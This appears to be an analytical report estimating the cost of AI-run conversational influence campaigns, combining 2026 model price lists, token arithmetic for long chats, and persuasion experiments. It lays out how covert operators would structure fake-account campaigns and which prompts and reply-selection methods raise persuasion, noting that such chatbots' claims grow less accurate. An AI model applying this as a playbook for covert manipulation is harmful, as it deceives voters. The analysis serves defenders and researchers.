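# The cost of personalized influence campaigns run through AI conversation, now and to 2030

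## Conversational influence campaigns and the parts of their cost

An influence operation is an organized attempt to shift public opinion or a political outcome while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and hired firms run them. The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that was paying people to post on social media by 2014. Its staff wrote posts and spread them through fake accounts to whoever happened to scroll past.

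In a conversational campaign, an AI system exchanges messages with individuals to change their political views, instead of publishing to an audience. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this method affordable because a model can hold separate conversations with thousands of people at once and fit its arguments to what each of them writes.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) counts a campaign as an influence operation only if the people responsible conceal their identity or their intentions. A political party that invites voters to argue with a clearly labelled chatbot on its website conceals neither, so its campaign falls outside this definition. The party still has to pay for the conversations, and much of the evidence on cost comes from open experiments of this kind.

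The price of AI-written text is the easiest cost to measure and may be the least important. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used press reports of Russian pay and workloads to estimate that a human-written propaganda post cost about $0.44 on average. A model could write one for $0.0006 to $0.024, making it 18 to 730 times cheaper. But Musser priced only the writing, and noted that for some operations writing costs less than maintaining fake accounts or finding the right channels. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also note that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are consistent with this, since the people behind them typically used AI together with websites and social media accounts,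 which also cost money.

### Three forms of campaign

How a campaign spends its money depends on how its conversations begin. A campaign with an open chatbot advertises it, and people choose to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested chatbots that argued for particular policies, including lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants. They then bought advertisements on Meta to see whether ordinary users would start a conversation. An open chatbot needs no fake accounts and little supervision. Most of the money goes to getting people to start talking, since everything else on their phones also competes for their attention.

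Fake accounts that reply to strangers avoid the cost of attracting an audience, because the strangers are already arguing under a post. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI described in August 2026, operators used ChatGPT to write replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, typically asking them to follow a front organization's channel. For about four months, University of Zurich researchers ran AI-powered accounts, without authorization, in a Reddit forum where people post opinions and ask others to change their minds. Running such accounts involves the cost of creating them, keeping them credible, replacing those the platform removes, and having people supervise them.

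The number of people a campaign needs depends on how far its operator trusts the software. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the most automated case, a "swarm" of AI-run personas that keep their identities and memories, adapt to replies in real time and need minimal human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with African information ecosystems, uses "swarm" only for systems with some autonomy. By that definition, people who use generative AI to manage a set of accounts may be running only an AI-assisted operation, which still has to pay staff.

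The most laborious form is a one-to-one relationship that lasts for weeks or months. Its best-documented examples come from fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds an emotional bond through a long exchange of messages and then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes the present workforce as trafficked or coerced people in scam compounds, each managing dozens of conversations at once. A language model could do much of that typing. A scammer recovers the cost of those months from the victim's savings, but a political operator earns no money when a voter changes sides and so would probably save this treatment for a few valuable targets.

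### Tokens, models and measured effects

Models read and write text in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Inference means running a trained model to produce an output, and companies usually price it per million tokens, with different rates for what the model reads and what it writes. The customer pays for more than the visible conversation. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the median participant typed 98.5 words and the chatbot 258, or about 475 tokens in total. The model also had to read its instructions and, before each new reply, the conversation so far. Some models also write hidden reasoning, which the customer pays for. A lower price per million tokens therefore doesn't always make a conversation cheaper.

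An operator can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer seeing what they do with it. The operator then pays for hardware, owned or rented, instead of paying the developer for tokens.

To measure whether a conversation changed people's minds, researchers need to estimate what those people would have thought without it. They randomly assign people to the conversation or to a control group, ask both groups the same questions afterwards, and compare the answers. Chen and colleagues showed their control group a video on an unrelated subject. If 53% of the people who talked to a chatbot support a policy and 40% of the control group do, the effect is 13 percentage points. That means 13 more supporters for every hundred people who talked to the chatbot, after subtracting anyone the conversation moved the other way. Chen and colleagues found an effect of about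 13 points on the tuition question immediately after the conversation and about 5 points five weeks later.

Other studies report the average movement on a rating scale, which does not convert directly into the number of people who changed sides. A mean shift of ten points on a 100-point scale could come from a tenth of the participants moving from one end to the other, or from everyone moving ten points while hardly anyone changes sides. The rate at which an effect fades also depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues' effect shrank to about 38% of its original size on the single tuition question. On a five-point index that averaged three related questions, it fell from 0.363 to 0.206, or 57% of its original size.

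### The cost of one changed mind

Recruitment cost is what it takes to get one person to start talking. Account cost covers creating, keeping and replacing the accounts through which a covert campaign speaks. Staff cost is the human labour of planning, supervising and repairing, and inference cost is the model's reading and writing. Adding the four up per person reached, where "reached" means that the person actually exchanged messages, and dividing by the lasting effect gives the price of a changed mind:

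> cost per changed mind = (recruitment + accounts + staff + inference, per person reached) / (effect size × real-world discount × share of the effect that lasts)

The effect size comes from an experiment and is written as a fraction, so 13 points is 0.13. The real-world discount is the fraction of that effect that remains outside the experiment, where nobody has asked people to pay attention and they also see rival messages. The last factor is the fraction of the remaining effect that lasts until the date that matters, such as election day. A changed mind is one extra person who holds the view on that date because of the campaign. Chen and colleagues call this a vote, which overstates the result, because someone can be persuaded about college tuition and still vote as before or not vote at all.

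An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. A covert campaign gets 10,000 people talking. For each of them it spends $2.00 on recruitment, $0.50 on accounts, $1.40 on staff and $0.10 on inference, which is $4.00 a head and $40,000 in all. In an experiment the conversation moves opinion by 10 points; half of that survives in the real world, and 40% of what survives lasts until the election. The lasting effect is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, and $4.00 divided by 0.02 is $200. The campaign has bought 200 changed minds. Altering one number at a time gives the following, all of it equally invented:

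| Change to the invented campaign | Cost per changed mind |
|---|---|
| None | $200 |
| Inference becomes free | $195 |
| Recruitment cost halves | $150 |
| Staff cost disappears | $130 |
| Share that lasts doubles, to 80% | $100 |
| Real-world discount drops from 50% to 5% | $2,000 |

Cutting a cost can save no more than that cost's share of the total. Token prices have fallen steeply, but inference is only a fortieth of the spending here, so even free tokens would reduce the total by just 2.5%. A change to a factor in the denominator, however, affects the whole sum. The ranking would change with other numbers. For example, inference might become a serious expense if a relationship ran to several thousand messages.

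The real-world discount is also the least understood factor. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of a persuasive video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, which alone implies a sixty-fold range in the cost of changing one person's mind. They applied no discount to their chatbot and acknowledge that this may overstate its effect, since the paid survey-takers in their experiments seemed more persuadable or readier to engage than people who arrived through the Meta advertisements.

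The average cost per person also depends on the size of the campaign, because a larger campaign spreads its fixed costs over more people. On Musser's figures, a machine-written post saves about $0.43, so a campaign recovers $10,000 of set-up costs after about 23,000 posts. That holds only if nobody checks the posts. If a person reviews each draft, wages are again the largest cost, and Musser estimated the largest saving on content at about 70%. The terms also affect one another. Longer conversations use more inference but may persuade better, and paying people to talk may attract those who want the money and care little about the subject.

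Some operators have goals that the formula has no term for. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the Internet Research Agency, for example, also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust.

### One campaign, many prices

The hypothetical campaign's cost can be correctly stated in several other ways. Inference costs one cent per message, or ten cents per conversation if the AI sends each person ten messages. The full cost is $4.00 per person who talks to the AI. If only one in a hundred people who see the invitation accept it, the full cost is four cents per person who sees it. The cost per changed mind, $200, is 20,000 times the inference cost per message.

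Real figures vary in much the same way. Chen and colleagues paid about $0.05 per conversation for inference, or $3.68 including the advertisements that brought people in. In a second round of advertising, 8,253 people saw the invitation and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The cost per person "reached" is therefore more than a hundred times lower if it counts everyone who saw the invitation than if it counts only those who talked to the chatbot. News coverage can leave the unit unclear. The paper gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, but Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gave $48 to $75 "per voter", although the cost per voter who talked was a twentieth of that.

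Output is also a misleading measure of a campaign's reach. According to Schroeder and colleagues, one percent of users saw 70% of the content from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter. A campaign can have a low price per post, or even per view, and still be seen mostly by the same few people.

The Reddit experiment shows how easily one could arrive at a startlingly low cost per changed mind. The Decoder reported that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "Deltas", which posters in that forum award to people who change their view. That is one Delta for every 13 comments. If inference cost one cent per comment, a figure assumed here for illustration, each changed mind would cost 13 cents. This estimate leaves out the cost of the accounts and four months of the researchers' time. It also assumes that the AI caused every change of view and that the changes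 lasted, though some posters would have changed their minds anyway after reading human replies.

### Why defenders watch the cost

Cost matters to platforms, governments and AI companies because more actors can afford a cheap tactic, and they can use it on more people and for longer. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, argued that language models could bring influence operations within reach of new kinds of actor and make personalized messages cheaper. *Tailored Truths* (2025) applies this argument to local council elections, which small political groups could afford to target at the lower cost. Turnout in such elections is only around 15%, so fewer votes decide the result, but most of the people a campaign persuades will not vote. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI personas to stay in a community around the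 clock and shift its discussions gradually, which would be very expensive for a human team.

They also argue that defence should aim to raise the attacker's costs and the risk of discovery, because foolproof prevention is not possible. The formula gives some idea of which cost increases would have the most effect. In the invented campaign, doubling the cost of inference adds $5 to the cost of changing one person's mind, while doubling the cost of recruitment adds $100. In Musser's model, likewise, AI companies that monitor their customers for propaganda impose little cost on an operator who can switch to a language model run on the operator's own machines.

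## What AI-written conversation costs, from price records

Companies that sell access to language models publish their prices, so inference is the one cost of a conversational campaign that anyone can look up. These prices show that matching the performance of any given older model has become much less expensive. But the newest and most capable models cost more per token in late 2026 than their counterparts did a year earlier. Which price matters to a campaign depends on how capable a model it needs.

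### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) measures how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Five cover general knowledge, PhD-level science questions, mathematics and programming. In the sixth, Chatbot Arena, people compare the answers of two chatbots. For each benchmark, the researchers set a threshold, such as the score of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They then picked out each later model that reached the threshold at a lower price than any model before it, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices to get the yearly rate of decline. Each price is an average of the input and output prices, with input counting three times as much.

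The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year, so an answer that cost $40 one year would cost $1 the next.

Prices fell unevenly, which a single yearly rate doesn't show. Matching GPT-4 on the science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.13 by May 2024. Seven months later the lowest price was $0.12, although the model available at that price scored 53%, compared with GPT-4's 33%. The steepest trends are also based on very little data. Epoch AI's trend for matching GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on the same questions is based on four prices between May and December 2024. On Chatbot Arena, the benchmark closest to ordinary conversation, the price of matching GPT-4 fell from $37.50 to $0.07 per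 million tokens in under 19 months.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found a much slower decline, by a factor of around 5 to 10 a year. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell among the rest. It fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 on competition mathematics. The estimate for software repair was 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points and its interval includes no fall at all.

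Hidden reasoning explains part of the gap. Epoch AI left out the models that use it because their price per token would be misleading, while Gundlach and colleagues included them and counted every token. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark, the yearly price drop shrank, in the worst case, from a factor of 400 to a factor of 200.

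Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the years before their data begin. Epoch AI's figures don't support this very well, since its median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when it excluded models from before January 2024. The two results are compatible if prices fell fastest during 2024 and more slowly afterwards. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues had reported in an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, which used prices from mid-2025, that the overall decline seemed to be slowing. Their later study also has nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI's, so a single unusually cheap release affects its result less.

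How fast the price falls depends heavily on the model's ability. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on the science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group and only 1.7 for the lowest. A campaign that can use a weak model has therefore already seen most of its savings.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

How long the decline can continue depends on its causes. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to such a model, so competition should push its price down to roughly what it costs to run. If prices in general fall faster than open-weight prices, the difference is probably due to sellers accepting lower margins.

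On the science questions, prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for open-weight models and 5.3 for all models together. Dividing the second figure by the first leaves a factor of about 1.2 for competition. On mathematics the figures were 4.7 and 11.7, which leaves 2.5 for competition. Hardware costs for a fixed amount of computing fall by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing the open-weight decline by 1.4 leaves a little over 3, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and designs that use only part of the model for each token.

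DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, is an example of progress in algorithms. Its predecessor used 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, for every token. According to DeepSeek (2026), V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion to read a token and 16 billion to write one. It also needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation. Both changes make reading cheaper, and reading accounts for most of the cost of a long conversation.

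Competition is easier to see in OpenAI's price cut of July 30, 2026, which lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80% only five weeks after the company announced the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI to justify its prices. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, pointed out that Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost without the cut. OpenAI instead wrote about efficiency improvements that its models help its engineers find. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 80% came out of OpenAI's margin. This matters for forecasts because competition can lower a price only to the cost of running the model, while algorithms and hardware can keep reducing that cost.

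### Prices in late 2026

The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. "Cached input" is text that the model has recently read and the seller has stored in processed form.

| Model | Date of price | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (frontier, closed) | late November 2026 | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (cheap, closed) | from September 22, 2026 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
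| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | from September 10, 2026 | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 |

The first row comes from OpenAI's price list. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same $8 and $40 for Anthropic's leading model, with cached input at $0.20. The Luna prices are also from OpenAI, and the release date is from Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). Astra costs exactly 80 times as much as Luna for both input and output.

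DeepSeek's price is for off-peak hours, and TechNode (2026) reported that the company charges twice as much at peak times. Other companies host the same model, and those listed in Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* charged between $0.105 and $0.30 for input and between $0.42 and $1.20 for output. An open-weight model therefore has no single price, even without considering the option of running it on one's own hardware.

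Prices for the cheapest models have fallen very fast. Luna cost $1 and $6 in June 2026, and a customer who switched to the new version in September paid about a tenth as much. But list prices sometimes rise. Google charges $0.25 and $1.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and $0.30 and $2.50 for the newer 3.5 version. DeepSeek once sold its V4-Flash model for $0.14 and $0.28, but its later *Models & Pricing* list had an updated version at $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak and twice that at peak hours.

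### Whether the best model is getting cheaper

The price of OpenAI's leading model fell for almost three years and then rose. By Epoch AI's average, which weights input and output prices three to one, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024. VePrompts' *OpenAI: GPT-5.2 API Pricing* lists the December 2025 model at $1.75 for input and $14 for output, an average of $4.81. GPT-5.5 averaged $11.25 in the first half of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, averaged $20, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averages $16. The price has more than tripled in a year but is still less than half of GPT-4's original price.

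Anthropic's prices moved differently over a shorter period. The company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 and $50, which it described as less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Fable 5.2 then cost 20% less than Fable 5.

A customer pays for a finished task, and a better model may need fewer tokens and attempts to finish it, as OpenAI argued for GPT-6 Astra. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite in the period they studied. The cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, largely because the best models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. It isn't clear that persuasion would follow either pattern. A chatbot's message can't be much longer than its reader is willing to read, so token use could grow a great deal only through hidden reasoning or longer memory.

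### The token count of a long conversation

Because a model rereads the conversation before each reply, the bill for a session grows with the square of its length, as Oz, a software engineer, notes in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*. Suppose that the instructions and a profile of the person take up *s* tokens, and that each exchange (one message from the person and one from the model) adds *m* tokens. The model reads *s* tokens before its first reply, *s* + *m* before its second, *s* + 2*m* before its third, and so on. Over *n* exchanges this comes to:

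> input tokens read ≈ *ns* + *mn*(*n* − 1)/2

A conversation with *s* = 2,000, *m* = 350 and *n* = 100 might cover a few weeks of regular messages. In each exchange, the model writes 300 tokens, or about 225 words, and the person writes 50. Input totals about 1.9 million tokens, of which 200,000 are instructions and 1,732,500 are repeated history. Output totals 30,000 tokens. (The formula leaves out each newest message from the person, which would add only 5,000 tokens of input.) The conversation is 35,000 tokens long, so the customer pays for the model to read about 55 times as much text as the two sides exchange.

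An operator could also limit the history to the latest 3,000 tokens, or between eight and nine exchanges. Input then falls to about 486,000 tokens, at the price of a chatbot that forgets what the person wrote last week unless something else records it. At the list prices above, 100 exchanges with one person would cost:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | $16.66 | $0.21 | $0.31 |
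| Full history, with caching | $2.32 | $0.04 | $0.03 |
| Last 3,000 tokens, no caching | $5.08 | $0.06 | $0.09 |
| Last 3,000 tokens, instructions cached | $3.58 | $0.05 | $0.06 |

Cost rises faster than conversation length when the full history is resent with each exchange and not cached. Under those conditions, ten exchanges cost about 41 cents with Astra and half a cent with Luna, and 100 exchanges cost about 41 times as much. With Luna or DeepSeek's model, 100 exchanges still cost less than a tenth of the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid per conversation, including advertising. With Astra and no caching, inference alone for 100 exchanges would cost more than four times that amount.

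Inference for a campaign that held 100 exchanges with each of 10,000 people would cost about $2,100 with Luna, $3,100 with DeepSeek's model and $167,000 with Astra. It is therefore a serious expense only for operators who want a frontier model and long conversations.

### What caching changes

Caching works when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. If each request includes the full history, it repeats the previous request and adds an exchange at the end, so only about 37,000 of the 1.9 million input tokens are new. With Astra, caching cuts the input cost of the whole conversation from $15.46 to $1.12, even though OpenAI charges extra for putting text into the cache.

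Limiting the history can undo this saving. Each time the oldest exchange drops out, the text after the instructions begins differently, and the operator pays full price for the model to read the remaining history. With caching, the chatbot that keeps the full history is cheaper in all three columns of the table. Keeping the full history over a hundred exchanges therefore costs an operator almost nothing extra, provided that the replies come quickly.

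Political conversations over a messaging app may be slow, and cached text can expire between messages. OpenAI sells storage for 30 minutes or 12 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* (Kharisma, 2026) lists 5 minutes or an hour for Anthropic's model. Google instead charges $1 per million tokens for each hour of storage with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Re-reading from that cache saves $0.27 per million tokens, so after about 16 minutes the storage costs more than one re-reading saves. If someone answers once a day, the operator will usually pay close to the uncached price. OpenAI also offers a smaller discount of 40% for requests that can wait up to eight hours, which would reduce the $16.66 conversation to about $10.

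Other charges can exceed the cost of the text. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each reply, 100 replies cost an extra $4.00 with Astra, nearly tripling the cached price. The same reasoning adds only five cents with Luna. OpenAI also charges one cent for each web search, plus the cost of the tokens in the results. Searching for evidence before each of 100 replies would add $1.00 in search fees, almost five times the uncached cost of the conversation with Luna.

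### What price lists leave out

None of these benchmarks measures persuasion. Chatbot Arena comes closest, but people there choose the answer they prefer, and an answer can please people without changing their minds. An operator has reason to pay 80 times as much for Astra only if larger models persuade better, which can be established only through experiments with people. If a weak model is good enough, inference already costs a few cents per person, and further price declines will make little difference. If persuasion keeps improving with the best models, the relevant price is theirs, which tripled during 2026.

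Price lists also omit the cost of running an open-weight model on one's own machines, which an operator would have to pay to keep outside companies from seeing the conversations. Such an operator could still use a capable model, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would not fit on such a card, because even at half a byte per parameter it would take up 276 gigabytes, many times the card's memory.

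The lowest price among commercial hosts is a rough guide to the running cost, but a host shares its hardware among many customers and processes their requests together. A single campaign with its own machines might leave them idle for much of the day, and it would have to pay someone to maintain them.

Even the hosts' own costs are uncertain. An unnamed industry insider said in June 2026 that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity (Global Times, *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026). Yet Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists an updated V4-Flash at $0.09 and $0.18, about a third below the $0.14 and $0.28 that DeepSeek once charged for V4-Flash. Unless Doubleword is selling at a loss, running the model must cost less than the insider suggested.

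## How far a conversation changes minds, from controlled experiments

Controlled experiments provide the effect size used to calculate the cost per changed mind. They also help show whether a campaign gains anything by paying for a frontier model. In the largest set of experiments, chatbots moved opinion by about nine points on a 100-point scale. Instructing the chatbots to argue with facts increased the effect more than giving them personal data about the listener. More than half of the effect had faded after a month.

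### Conversation, model size and training

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, talked to one of 19 language models that argued for it, and rated it again. The positions covered 707 issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

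Other participants instead read a 200-word message written by the same model. The conversation moved opinion further than the message, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5 (52% more). An operator who can get people to read 200 words but not to talk for nine minutes would therefore still get about two-thirds of the effect, if people read as carefully as paid participants do.

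Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an extra 1.6 points of opinion change (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.1). The pattern was clearest among open-weight models that the researchers gave identical chat training. Among the companies' own chatbots, the increase was only 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger, moved it by 10.5 and 9.1.

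The companies' chatbots also differ in their post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. This difference is larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing.

The researchers also tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-weight models. It raised a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained only 0.6 points. Training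 open-weight models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

A model of that size can run on a laptop, but the method behind the result was expensive. The replies were picked by a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports paying participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, not counting time spent on the survey questions. An operator who obtained such data would save that money, but the researchers withhold most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

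Prompting costs almost nothing and was about as effective. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions, and the best told the model to present a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, have a good reputation among human campaigners, but both did worse than the bare instruction. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

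The claims also became less accurate. With the fact-heavy prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

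Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people, though. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, its claims became less accurate but not more persuasive. An operator thus has little reason to lie on purpose or to pay for fact-checking. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

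### Candidates and votes

People hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about most policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues), 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the overall effect at 2 to 3 points, about a third of which remained a month later. On a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits.

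Participants can change their rating without changing their vote. One referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* noted that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint. The answers about voting are a closer measure of how many people changed their minds. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the Harris chatbot, and the Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. A candidate therefore gained about two declared votes, or slightly fewer, per hundred conversations. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically has an effect of less than one percentage point.

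The gains were larger in Canada's 2025 federal election. The share of participants who intended to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points after a conversation with a pro-Carney chatbot, and the share who intended to vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with a pro-Poilievre chatbot. These are before-and-after changes, with no control group to show what would have happened without the conversations.

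Lin and colleagues also compared people who talked to opposing chatbots and found gains of 8.4 and 9.8 points in Canada, and 9.5 and 6.3 points for the two main candidates in Poland's presidential election. These figures combine the effect of one chatbot with its rival's effect in the other direction, so they overstate the effect a single campaign would be paying for.

Here too, the chatbot arguing for Poilievre was less persuasive when told to avoid facts and evidence, and its gain fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same instruction made no significant difference for the chatbot arguing for Carney.

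### AI against paid human persuaders

Until recently there was little evidence on whether AI persuades better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven publications that met its criteria, and most of their comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation. The human persuaders in such studies were often untrained survey workers.

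Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for people who could persuade better than AI. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text with either a human or an AI system, without knowing which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were told to use plenty of information.

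The researchers recruited their human persuaders in several ways:

- Random laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.
- Tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 laypeople, who had competed over four rounds.
- Elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research.
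- Professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The table adds the price of their labour, which comes from multiplying hourly pay by the median conversation length of 14 minutes.

| Persuader | Hourly pay | Pay per conversation | Average bonus per conversation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
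| Random laypeople | £12 | £2.80 | – | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | £5.60 | £8 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | £7.00 | £8.50 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 | £7.00 | £10 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | £33 | – | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points. (The coached debaters' row adds up to 13.8 because AI did slightly better in that experiment.) None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

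In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations with notes on how much each had shifted the other person's view, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasion could have been due to chance.

Expensive persuaders were also poor value. The canvassers earned nearly 12 times as much per hour as the random laypeople but moved opinion by only 2.2 points more. The pay in the table is a minimum because it leaves out preparation and time spent waiting for a partner. Someone who handled several chats at once, as workers in scam compounds do, would cost less per conversation, but good replies take time, and the debaters needed about 95 seconds for each.

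In a typical conversation, the AI wrote six replies of about 294 words. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each message from the person takes 50, as in the earlier example, the conversation would cost about 24 cents with the frontier model GPT-6.2 Astra at late-2026 prices and 0.3 cents with GPT-6 Luna. Even Astra costs less than a tenth as much as a layperson on £12 an hour, and the models the researchers tested were almost three times as persuasive as those laypeople.

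The more a campaign spends on finding people to talk to, the less reason it has to save money on the model. The invented campaign in the first section spent $3.90 per person on everything except inference. Choosing Astra, a frontier model, over the cheaper Luna for a conversation of this length would raise its total cost by about 6%. If the effect with Luna were 9 or 10 points, an improvement of about 0.6 points would offset that increase. Nobody has published a comparison of how persuasive these two models are, but differences of that size are common among the chatbots in the 2025 experiments.

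In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence.

### The price of writing like a person

AI's advantage over the experts seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies were more than five times as long as the debaters' and arrived in under a second. To test this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to roughly 50 words per message and made them wait about 92 seconds before each reply. These limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, leaving it level with the coached debaters.

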